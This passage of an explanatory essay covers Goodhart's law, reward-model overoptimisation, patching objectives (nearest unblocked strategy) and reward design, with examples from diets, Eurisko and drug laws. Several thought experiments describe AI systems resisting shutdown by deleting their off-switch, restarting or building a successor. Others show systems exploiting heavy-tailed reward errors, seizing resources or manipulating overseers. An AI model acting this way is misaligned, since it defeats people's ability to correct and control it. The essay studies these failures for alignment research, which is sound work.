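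Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate with "disciplined skepticism", by combining it with what one expected before seeing it. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves towards the prior expectation. For example, anyone who expects a liquid to be mostly water would discount an entry of zero for water. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probability distributions for the true values and the errors, and that it isn't obvious where to get them.

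### The kinds of Goodhart's law

People who discuss such failures usually cite Goodhart's law, in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 remark was narrower, covering statistical regularities that break down once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal.

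Regressional Goodhart is essentially the optimiser's curse. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest kind to beat, with Bayesian methods. The two views are compatible, because a Bayesian correction gives the right expected value for the top-scoring option but can't recover the information that the noise hid.

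In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the shared-budget example, more of the proxy meant more true value up to $a = 90$, and less beyond that. Corner solutions occur even when the objective is exactly right, so they are not a Goodhart effect in themselves, but they send the optimiser to amounts far outside the range in which anybody has tested the objective. Dry weight may be a fair guide to how filling a bowl of bran is, but a useless one for two pounds of it. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can be sudden.

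Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict quality may learn to reward length. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

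Dantzig met neither of these last two kinds, because a program that prints a menu cannot change what is in the food. A system that acts in the world can change the things its objective measures, so more can go wrong with it than the three mechanisms described above account for.

### When strong optimisation stays harmless

Whether optimising hard for an imperfect measure ends badly depends largely on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of individual wealth, the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, so enormous values are rare but not negligible. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, such values practically never occur.

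Suppose the true values of many options follow a standard normal distribution, and each option's score is its true value plus an independent error. If the errors are also standard normal, about half of any very high score is real, so options that score above 10 have an average true value of about 5, and those that score above 100 average about 50. If instead the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, those averages fall to about 0.2 and 0.02, compared with 0 for options picked at random. A score of 100 is then far more likely to come from one huge error than from an exceptional option, so stricter selection picks options with larger errors without raising their average true value.

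Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When the errors are independent of true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with it, the average true value of the selected options falls back to that of a random option as the threshold rises. When the errors are light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit.

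To train a language model with human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, they usually subtract a penalty from its score for moving away from the original language model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

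Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty gives no guarantee if the reward is heavy-tailed. A language model could behave as before almost all the time and occasionally produce an answer with an extremely high score. If answers scoring above a high threshold $t$ have probability $c/t$, they add roughly $c$ or more to the average reward. As $t$ grows, the divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero, and so does the penalty, but the added reward remains. Choosing a larger $c$ can make the reward arbitrarily high. If only the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the answers are on average no better than the original model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty raises that value without limit.

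To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although one model's distribution for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring sequences and found none that scored high enough to exploit the penalty. These results are some evidence for light tails, but they come from only two small models, and no search can cover more than a tiny part of the possible sequences.

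Light tails should make strong optimisation safe, yet earlier experiments with small reward models had found that true performance falls when training goes too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that their assumption of independence fails. In their example, true value is standard normal, and only mediocre options, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error. These errors are normally distributed with mean zero. Even so, almost every option with a very high score is a mediocre one with a large positive error, so the average true value at the top can't rise much above 1 however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation appears to give 1, which doesn't affect their point.) If the options with errors instead had true values between −2 and −1, the top scorers would be worse than a random choice.

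*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of the law when the discrepancy between measure and goal is normally distributed. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so pushing the measure higher does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence.

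One precaution is to cap the reward, since a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues say this works in some settings, such as training on Atari games, where developers clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But they warn against it where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to consider the size of gains or losses beyond the limit.

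## Why a patch leads to a neighbouring failure

A patch removes one result but leaves in place whatever made that result score well. When Dantzig limited the bran in his diet, the next menu called for the same weight of molasses instead. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy" and argued that people should expect it whenever they try to make a powerful AI system safe by ruling out its bad plans one at a time.

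### The nearest unblocked strategy

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky describes an AI system whose objective ranks plan $X$ highest. The programmers dislike $X$, so they add a penalty $P$ that they think covers $X$ and everything like it. The system may then choose the nearest unblocked strategy, $X'$, which is the plan most similar to $X$ that doesn't trigger $P$.

Similarity plays no part in the search itself, which only compares scores. But plans that resemble $X$ usually score well for the same reasons that $X$ does. Suppose the scores of two candidates never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them, and a patch forbids everything within distance $\delta$ of $X$. Candidates just outside the patch, if there are any, then score at least about $f(X) - L\delta$. If the best acceptable candidate scores $v$, it can win only when

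$$\delta \ge \frac{f(X) - v}{L}$$

If the patch is smaller, a bad candidate at its edge still scores higher than the best acceptable one, so a patch that fits tightly around the observed failure is likely to fail. The inequality concerns only scores, though, and the new winner may be far from $X$ if a candidate there scores even higher.

Yudkowsky's main example is an imaginary AI system that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. It switches to cocaine, so they penalise every currently prohibited drug, and it then considers inventing a new one. As they add more penalties, it plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it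 voluntarily. After one more penalty, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit it if it resists.

In this story, the search space grows between patches, whereas Dantzig seems to have changed his list of foods only by removing vinegar. Good behaviour after a patch shows only that the system has found no higher-scoring bad plan among those it can currently generate.

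### A calorie budget with three absurd foods

An invented example shows how many patches such a problem needs. Someone has 1,500 calories a day to spend and, like Dantzig, wants as much dry weight as possible. Three absurd foods and an ordinary mixed diet supply the following:

| Food | Dry weight per calorie (g) |
|---|---|
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 |
| C | 0.38 |
| Ordinary mixed diet | 0.25 |

The ordinary diet would score 375 g. The optimiser instead spends every calorie on A, and successive caps give these results:

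| Caps in force (calories) | Best diet (calories) | Dry weight (g) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 of A | 750 |
| A at 30 | 30 of A, 1,470 of B | 603 |
| A at 30, B at 200 | 30 of A, 200 of B, 1,270 of C | 578 |
| A at 30, B and C at 200 | 30 of A, 200 of B, 200 of C, 1,070 of the ordinary diet | 439 |

The general rule follows from moving a single calorie. Let $r_0$ be the dry weight per calorie of the ordinary diet and $r_j$ that of food $j$. If $r_j$ is larger than $r_0$ and food $j$ is below its cap, moving one calorie from the ordinary diet to food $j$ adds $r_j - r_0$ to the score. The optimiser will therefore include none of the ordinary diet until every food that scores above it has reached its cap. If $c_j$ is the cap on food $j$, the ordinary diet gets a share only when

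$$\sum_{j:\, r_j > r_0} c_j < 1500$$

Every absurd food that scores above the ordinary diet needs its own cap, because a single uncapped food makes the sum of the caps infinite. That sum must also be small enough, since eight absurd foods capped at 200 calories each would use up the whole budget. Nobody knows how many of the foods on Dantzig's much longer list scored above a normal dinner.

The cap on B lowers the score by only 25 g because C scores almost as well, so someone watching the score would hardly notice the patch. After the last cap, the diet still contains the maximum allowed amounts of A, B and C, which add up to 430 calories of absurd food a day.

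If a shop starts selling a new food, D, with 0.45 g per calorie, the optimiser allots 1,470 calories to it and the score rises to 677 g. The caps worked only for the foods on sale when they were written, so this is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's happiness story.

One constraint can replace many caps if the absurd foods share a measurable fault, such as too much salt. But A, B and C may have nothing in common except a high score.

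### When patching comes to an end

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that patches always fail. He expects the problem to recur under three conditions.

A patch leads to a neighbouring failure only if the system searches for whatever meets a criterion. If plan $X$ is attractive because it leads to some goal, a similar plan may lead there too, and the search can find it after a patch blocks $X$. A machine that carries out a fixed list of steps has no alternative plan to switch to.

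There must also be too many options for anyone to check, as with drugs, where nobody can list every way of giving one to someone. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a programmer who makes her program avoid the centre square can look through the other eight squares and confirm that none does the same job as the centre. She could even examine every position, since there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ ways to fill the board.

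Finally, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value in that domain. Chess doesn't meet this condition. It has far too many positions to check, and human players often can't tell which move is best, but the rules define checkmate exactly. A programmer can therefore specify what counts as winning and leave the choice of moves to the search, without adding patches to say which positions are good. Yudkowsky adds that a very weak early program might still replace one failure with a similar one. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some reason, forbidding that move might well make it move the queen to the left edge.

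Yudkowsky argues that telling a system to do $X$, but not in any worthless way, is not enough, because "worthless" is a short description only for people. "Poisonous" is also a single word, but an exact description of which substances are poisonous would be enormously complicated. "Worthless" covers even more, and he doubts that a set of examples chosen by people would cover it all.

Christiano agreed in the comments that maximising $X$ minus an ad hoc penalty looks doomed. He saw this as a reason against building AI systems that pursue an explicitly written goal, and he expected most reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that those designs would also end up maximising something over a rich set of options once somebody worked out the details. Their disagreement is much more about which systems people will build than about what happens when someone patches a written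 objective.

### Problems that resist patches

Yudkowsky's broader term for difficulties of this kind is "patch-resistant". According to Arbital's *Patch resistance*, someone who calls a problem patch-resistant thinks that most simple or naive solutions will fail to resolve it and will "just regenerate it somewhere else". The term doesn't mean that the problem is unsolvable.

Some problems resist patches because the unwanted behaviour helps with almost any goal, so blocking one form of it leaves the system with a reason to find another. Suppose programmers give an AI system a shutdown function. The system deletes it, because it can achieve more of its goal if nobody can turn it off. The programmers then subtract a million points from its score for deleting the function or preventing it from working, so the system lets the shutdown finish and restarts itself. They subtract a million points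 for continuing to operate after a shutdown, and the system builds a second system to carry on while the first is off.

Some objectives are hard to patch because what people want is complicated and the written objective is simple. Yudkowsky imagines a system built to increase smiling because smiling usually goes with happiness. It proposes to pin people's lips into a smile. The programmers switch the objective to the brain states behind smiles, and the system proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic changes that produce natural opiates. Each revision corrects one difference between the objective and what people want and leaves the others in place.

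Both sequences are thought experiments, but Yudkowsky also gives an example from the history of AI. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm, so a ringing alarm probably means there is a burglar, unless one learns that there was an earthquake. Early researchers tried to express such reasoning in formal logic, but each exception required another special rule, and the rules multiplied. Causal models later replaced these rules with a compact representation, in which the burglar and the earthquake are two possible causes of one alarm. The example supports the claim that endless special cases are a sign of a missing idea, though it doesn't show that a similarly compact idea exists for human values.

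### Eurisko's fleets

One real example comes from Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game from the early 1980s. Players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under rules that ran to more than a hundred pages. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program of the same name that designed fleets by simulating battles, changing the designs and keeping those that won. The game's designers had built a linear program of the game, which convinced them that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Most players brought similar fleets.

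Eurisko's fleet for the national tournament in July 1981 had 96 ships, nearly all slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy had about 20 ships. The first exchange of fire sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and five of the enemy's. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. If the other ships were losing, they could withdraw behind it, make repairs and restart the battle.

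Lenat won the tournament, and the organisers set about changing the rules. Housman (1982), in *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft in a file dated 4 February, complained that some games had run to 550 rounds without a result. The draft contains 15 numbered proposals, including these:

| Problem in the 1981 tournaments | Proposed patch |
|---|---|
| Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out | Give missiles a weight and limit the supply |
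| Some ships were statistically impossible to hit | Let a roll of 12 always hit a fighter |
| Ships could repair themselves unrealistically fast | Ban repairs in tournaments |
| Players used robots to get round the limit on pilots | Make the ban on robots more specific |

The robots are a clear case of a nearest unblocked strategy, which human players found. The draft also shows that people can spot the loophole a patch would open before anyone adopts it. It proposed letting raiding ships concentrate their fire on enemies in the reserve line, and a reviewer who signed himself BE replied that he could see problems with players hiding huge battlecraft between two fighters.

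The organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. Lenat ran Eurisko again under the 1982 rules, and it won with a new fleet, most of which was very fast and had no armour. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the organisers had announced the final rules only about a week before the event. Lenat told Johnson that this wouldn't have been enough time in the first year, but by 1982 Eurisko had general rules of thumb that still applied, such as choosing designs just short of extreme. The organisers then said they would discontinue the tournaments if Lenat entered and won again, so he stopped competing.

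The 1982 fleet used fast unarmoured ships where the first had used slow armoured ones, so the two were not closely alike. It kept some features of the first, such as having no large weapons, even though the new rules had made those weapons much cheaper. The case is therefore better evidence that patching one set of loopholes leaves others open than that the next failure will resemble the last.

Many of the loopholes were small. A hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough. A rule-writer could fix this in one sentence, but only after noticing the loophole among a hundred pages of other rules.

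Lenat checked the runs about every 12 hours, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones, and he divided the credit 60/40 between himself and the program. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that even this overstates Eurisko's share, and that Lenat won using the program as a tool. The division of credit matters little here, because Lenat and Eurisko together were searching the rules for a winning fleet, and a year of rule changes didn't stop them.

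### Laws that list drugs one by one

Yudkowsky notes that people sometimes behave in the same way when they expect a law to be applied literally. After lawmakers ban a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that the ban's wording just fails to cover. When a drug law names individual substances, for example, producers can switch to a slightly different substance, which may have similar effects and remain legal until lawmakers add it to the list.

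Officials count the substances that appear. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) uses the term "new psychoactive substances" for drugs of this kind. By the end of 2025 it was monitoring 1,050 of them, of which European countries had reported 50 for the first time that year, or about one a week, according to EUDA (2026). The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) keeps a worldwide count, which has grown as follows:

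| Date | Substances reported so far | Countries and territories reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | 1,396 | 153 |
| 6 August 2026 | 1,525 | 155 |

The earlier figures come from UNODC (2025) and the later ones from UNODC (2026), which also counts 110 substances that countries reported for the first time in 2025/6. In March 2026 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs placed three substances under international control. National laws cover many more, but new substances appear much faster than the Commission lists them.

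These totals are cumulative, so they can't fall, and they depend on how many laboratories are looking for new substances. Many substances also disappear, since the average one lasts less than two years in a national market. The number of new arrivals hasn't risen steadily either. UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025) shows that 2022 had the fewest first reports in a decade. The counts alone can't prove that bans cause new substances to appear, because producers might also introduce them to attract customers.

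EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026) describes producers as responding to controls with a "reactive replacement strategy", selling newer drugs and changing the chemicals used to make them in order to evade the controls. Its example is HHC, a substance similar to the active ingredient of cannabis. After governments agreed to control HHC internationally, other substances of the same general kind became widely available.

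A wider patch bans a whole class of substances by describing what its members have in common. In July 2025 China did this for the nitazenes, a group of very strong synthetic opioids. Detections of a different group, the orphines, then increased, which UNODC (2026) sees as a sign of a shift in the market. By May 2026 ten countries had reported cychlorphine, the most common orphine, and laboratories had found it in 182 drug seizures and 78 fatal overdoses.

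Cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, especially in North America, well before China's ban, so the ban alone doesn't explain its rise. The ban may have sped up a change already under way. It may also have reduced the supply of nitazenes, as intended, but the figures for orphines don't measure that.

Class-wide bans do force producers to find another family of drugs with similar effects, whereas under a list, a small alteration to a banned drug may be enough. In the earlier inequality, the class-wide ban increases $\delta$. This helps if other families are hard to find or make, but it isn't enough if one is already on sale. The UK's official advisers on drugs have now recommended a class-wide definition for the orphines as well.

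### Making the bad route harder

Yudkowsky's happiness story resembles an exchange that is common in introductions to AI risk. One person proposes a goal for a powerful AI system, and another describes how the system could satisfy it literally and still cause a catastrophe, like an evil genie in a folk tale. The first person adds a constraint, the second finds a way around it, and they continue until the first gives up.

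But a system can't always use a loophole that someone can describe. An AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible might try to take over the world for its resources. Suppose it is instead told to make at most a million paperclips, within a year, for less than 10,000 dollars, without causing any deaths. Taking over the world is difficult, and doing it within a year without a single fatal accident is much harder. The takeover would also gain the system very little, because an ordinary factory can make a million paperclips. On this view, constraints can leave some loopholes open, as long as using them is harder or less rewarding than doing the job properly.

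The calorie example is partly consistent with this. Patching ended there once no uncapped absurd food scored above the ordinary diet, and many worse foods may not have needed a cap. How much patching is needed depends on how many bad options outscore the good one, and on whether a single patch can lower the scores of many of them. A cap on food B affects only food B, while a time limit affects every slow plan, including ones nobody has thought of.

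Adding more safeguards can give less protection than expected. Suppose five constraints each fail half the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together about 3 per cent of the time. If one trick defeats them all, the figure is still 50 per cent. People who write five constraints in one afternoon are likely to overlook the same things in each, so the true figure may be much closer to 50 per cent than to 3.

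Replacing a maximum with a fixed target also helps less than it seems to. Suppose the calorie optimiser only has to reach 375 g. The ordinary diet now meets the target, but so does a diet of nothing but A, and the objective doesn't favour either. If the optimiser must also use as few calories as possible, it will choose 750 calories of A. The target removes the reason to keep increasing the amount, but something else has to favour the acceptable option. In the paperclip factory, the acceptable option takes less effort because the machines are already there. Such an advantage would be harder to find in a task that nobody yet knows how to do properly.

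Tight limits can prevent useful work as well as catastrophes. A system that considers only the next minute can't plan a takeover or a railway. For short, well-understood tasks, the argument that tight limits can prevent a catastrophe seems convincing. Yudkowsky is mainly worried about what happens when developers make the system more capable. He expects that anything they had to patch until it worked at one level of ability will probably break badly at a much higher one. Both claims could be true, since a constraint can prevent a catastrophe with today's system but fail to prevent one with its successor.

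### Learning what a patch was for

People can often tell what a rule is meant to prevent. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong asks whether an AI system could do the same. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They then forbid breaking blue vases, followed by red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with enamel decoration. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat these patches as examples and work out the general rule, which is not to break vases.

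Even the first patch requires some learning, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong's much more ambitious hope is that the robot would use patches such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" to infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children. He leaves open whether any set of examples is rich enough for this, and he worries that the system might learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

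One commenter was hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colours, so a network might learn it by default. Someone replied that this fails when the wrong rule is simpler. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "make people press the button" may fit the evidence more simply than what they intended. Another commenter thought the patches were unrealistically narrow, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. That is true, but the child already knows a lot about grandfathers and shops. Armstrong later said that he no longer really agreed with the post.

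*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers write an objective with particular situations in mind and that it works reasonably well in those situations. The system should therefore treat the objective as evidence of what the designers want, and as weaker evidence in situations they didn't consider.

In their model, an objective is a list of weights, one for each feature of the world. Let $w$ be the weights the designer really has in mind, $\tilde{w}$ the weights she writes down, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment she is thinking of. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average total of each feature when a system optimises $\tilde{w}$ in $\tilde{M}$. The chance that she writes $\tilde{w}$ depends on how good the resulting behaviour is by her true standard:

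$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the system's beliefs about the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M})\, P(w)$$

Suppose a robot can reach its target over six squares of dirt or four squares of grass. Its designer could write an objective that leads to either route, and she writes the one that leads to the dirt route. The true penalty might be three points for each square of grass and one for each square of dirt, which gives a total of 12 for the grass route and 6 for the dirt route. Or it might be one point for every square, which gives totals of 4 and 6. With $\beta = 1$, she would choose the dirt route with a probability of 99.8 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. A system that began by treating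 the two cases as equally likely should now assign a probability of 89 per cent to the one in which grass has the higher penalty.

If the map has no lava, the penalty for lava doesn't affect the robot's behaviour there, so the written objective provides no evidence about lava. A literal optimiser would still use whatever penalty the designer wrote, which might be zero. Under inverse reward design, the system remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

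Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The designer's maps had grass, dirt and a target, and the test maps also had lava. Their system drew many possible sets of weights from its beliefs and chose the route with the highest worst-case score across them. It mostly went round the lava, while a system that optimised the written objective literally was much more likely to drive through it. The method also helped when two features that always occurred together on the designer's maps appeared separately in the test, and when the robot had to identify terrain from indirect readings.

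A system this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar terrain even if it were better than dirt. The method also depends on the system noticing that something is new. It might have worked well for Dantzig's bran. If his ordinary meals had left the value of fibre uncertain, two pounds of bran would have multiplied that uncertainty, and the worst case would have looked terrible. The method would probably have missed the vinegar, because the wrong figure for its water content made it look like any other dry food.

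Later researchers applied the idea to repeated revision. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate objective for each environment and combined these as evidence about a single true objective. In their user studies, this was faster and gave better results than writing one objective for all the environments. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the system choose which objectives the designer would compare. This approach did better in new environments than the original method.

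Designers normally revise an objective after they happen to meet a case where it fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that searches for such cases during development and shows them to the designer, so that she can revise the objective earlier. In a simplified driving task, the method improved the car's behaviour in unfamiliar environments more quickly, but the designer still has to recognise bad driving.

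## Penalty weights, conflicting constraints and general penalties for side effects

Designers who keep revising an objective end up with constraints and penalties that affect one another. Several sensible constraints may be impossible to satisfy together. A new penalty may bring back a bad answer that an earlier penalty had removed.

### Constraints that conflict

Adding a constraint can only remove acceptable candidates, and Kun's three caps on food left none. *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (Aguilera Moreno, 2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary meal planning. Aguilera Moreno generated 270 problems by drawing 8, 15 or 25 foods at random from a list of 30. One method searched for combinations of whole servings within 5 per cent of targets for calories, protein, carbohydrate and fat. It found none in 140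 of the problems.

The failures depended heavily on the other constraints. When a meal could include anything from zero to ten servings of each food, 74 per cent of the problems had a solution. When every food had to appear at least once, none did. In the largest of those problems, 25 foods had to fit into a meal of 1,000 calories, an average of 40 calories a serving. Requiring variety and limiting calories are each reasonable, but the meal could not meet both constraints.

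Somebody then has to decide which constraint to relax. Software can often narrow the conflict to a few constraints, but choosing among them depends on what people care about.

### Choosing the weight of a penalty

Penalties avoid this dead end because they exclude nothing. If $f(x)$ is the original score and $p(x)$ measures the unwanted feature, the optimiser now maximises

$$f(x) - w\,p(x)$$

Someone has to choose the weight $w$, which sets how much of the original objective the optimiser will give up to avoid one unit of the unwanted feature.

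Suppose Kun's shopper doesn't cap milk but adds an imaginary charge to every 100 g of it. The optimiser minimises the price of the food plus the charge, with these results:

| Charge per 100 g of milk (cents) | Best diet | Shop price (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.9 | 4.15 kg milk, 0.1 kg broccoli | 4.53 |
| 1.9 to 17.2 | 4.08 kg milk, 0.17 kg oranges | 4.54 |
| Above 17.2 | 4.25 kg oranges | 11.57 |

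100 g of milk contains as much water as 100 g of oranges and costs 17.2 cents less. With a charge of 17 cents per 100 g, milk is still the cheapest source of water and the man drinks about four litres a day, but with a charge of 18 cents he drinks none. No charge reliably produces the one kilogram that a cap would allow, because even at exactly 17.2 cents almost any other amount is as good an answer as one kilogram.

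The jump occurs because everything in the problem, including the penalty, is linear. A penalty that grows faster than the amount of milk gives more control. If the charge is 0.86 cents times the square of the number of 100 g portions, the best diet has exactly 1 kg of milk, because at that point the charge rises at a rate of 17.2 cents a portion. Doubling the penalty weight halves the amount of milk. Another option is to charge only for milk above 1 kg, in which case any charge over 17.2 cents a portion gives the same diet as the cap.

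Weights also interact. With a charge of 20 cents on milk, the man gets 4.25 kg of oranges. He might reasonably respond by adding a charge of 10 cents on oranges. Each charge would have removed its target on its own, but with both in place 100 g of milk costs 30 cents and 100 g of oranges costs 37.2 cents, so the optimiser returns to the original diet of 4.15 kg of milk and a little broccoli.

Some trade-offs seem wrong whatever the weights. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a single score works only when the things it combines are measurable, comparable, stable across situations and legitimate to trade against each other. For example, a helpful answer doesn't make it acceptable for an AI system to disclose private data, but if privacy has only a finite weight, a helpful enough answer will outweigh the breach. Zhou and colleagues would therefore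 treat some requirements as constraints in the situations where they apply. This is convincing for privacy, but a system with many such constraints may again find that no action meets them all.

### Goals and priorities

Goal programming keeps the list of requirements but turns each one into a target that the answer may miss at a cost. For each nutrient $m$ with target $T_m$, let $A_m$ be the amount in the meal, $d_m^-$ the shortfall and $d_m^+$ the excess. The optimiser then solves

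$$\text{minimise } \sum_m w_m\,(d_m^+ + d_m^-) \quad \text{subject to } A_m + d_m^- - d_m^+ = T_m$$

Any meal can satisfy these equations, because the shortfall or excess makes up the difference. Aguilera Moreno sets each weight to $1/T_m$, so that missing any target by one per cent adds the same penalty. With targets of 600 calories, 45 g of protein, 67.5 g of carbohydrate and 16.7 g of fat, missing the protein target by a gram then adds about 13 times as much penalty as missing the calorie target by one calorie. A meal with 10 per cent too little protein, 10 per cent too much carbohydrate and 1.5 per cent too many calories would score 0.215, and one that meets every target would score zero.

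His method, which also requires whole servings, found a meal for all 270 problems. In the median case, the meal's largest miss was 6.3 per cent of the target. The strict method's median was 4 per cent, but that covers only the problems it could solve, which were presumably the easier ones. The usual practice is to solve for fractional servings and round afterwards. Choosing whole servings from the start gave a better meal in 66 per cent of cases and never a worse one, since rounding each food separately ignores their combined effect on the nutrients.

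An optimiser that always returns an answer may return one that isn't useful. In Wallingford and Masters' example, no diet of beans and squash alone met every limit. If calories became a goal and iron remained a limit, the optimiser would give the woman about 15 servings of beans a day and a small calorie shortfall. Telling her that she needs another food would help her more. Aguilera Moreno's software gives a similar kind of warning. Before it searches, it checks whether the chosen foods could reach each target, and if they can't, it reports the most they could supply.

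The choice of $1/T_m$ is also a judgement. It makes a 10% miss on fat count the same as a 10% miss on protein, and an excess count the same as a shortfall. Treating excess and shortfall equally may suit calories, but not salt. Goal programmers can give the two directions different weights. They can also minimise the largest miss, because minimising a weighted sum may leave one very large miss if the others are small.

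A strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, needs no weights between goals. The optimiser first finds the answers that come closest to the most important goal, then picks among those using the second goal, and so on. Suppose a strength athlete ranks protein above calories. The optimiser would choose a meal with exactly the right protein and 300 calories too many over a meal with perfect calories and a tenth of a gram too little protein. Lower goals affect the choice only when answers tie on all the higher ones, which is rare if the goals are exact quantities.

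Ties become common if the top goals have only a few possible values, such as met or not met. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) strictly orders the goals of an AI system that people should be able to correct, ranking keeping its off-switch accessible and caution about irreversible effects above the ordinary task. Access to the switch is either 1 or 0, so all plans that preserve it tie on that goal, and the system can use the later goals to choose between them. The same method would help the athlete, who could count protein as met if it is within 5 per cent of the target, although he would have to choose that margin.

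### A sweeping route that improved with one penalty

In *I got paid minimum wage to solve an impossible problem*, a computer science student writing as tiespetersen describes a penalty that did what he wanted. His job included sweeping the floor of an Albert Heijn supermarket. He divided the floor plan into tiles, marked the obstacles and wrote a program to find the shortest route that visited every free tile. The program made about a billion small changes to a route. At first it accepted changes that made the route longer, but towards the end it accepted only improvements.

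The resulting route was close to the shortest possible, but it had so many sharp turns that nobody would walk it. He added a penalty for turning, which was larger for turns of 180 degrees than for turns of 90 degrees. The new route was slightly longer and much smoother. By changing the penalty's weight, he could move gradually between short, jagged routes and longer, smooth ones.

Several things made this an easy case. He could see the fault in a picture of the route, and he could rerun the program freely. Only one consideration was missing, and the penalty measured it directly. Every candidate was still a walk around the shop that covered the floor, so there were no strange alternatives for the search to find.

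Smooth routes also add very little distance. On an open block of ten tiles by ten, every route that visits each tile once, moving one tile at a time without diagonals, has 99 steps. Going up and down the rows takes 18 turns, while other routes turn at almost every step. Since all these routes are the same length, even a small penalty is enough to favour the smooth ones. By contrast, moving Kun's shopper from milk to oranges more than doubled his bill.

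One reader suggested measuring time, counting one second for a step straight ahead and two for a step with a turn. Both parts of the score would then be in seconds, and anyone with a stopwatch could find the right weight. The student swept the floor in the normal way at work and never tested his route there, so the judgement that people could walk it is based on the picture.

### Added rewards that backfire

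In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the system may never reach it by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These added rewards can create new ways to score well.

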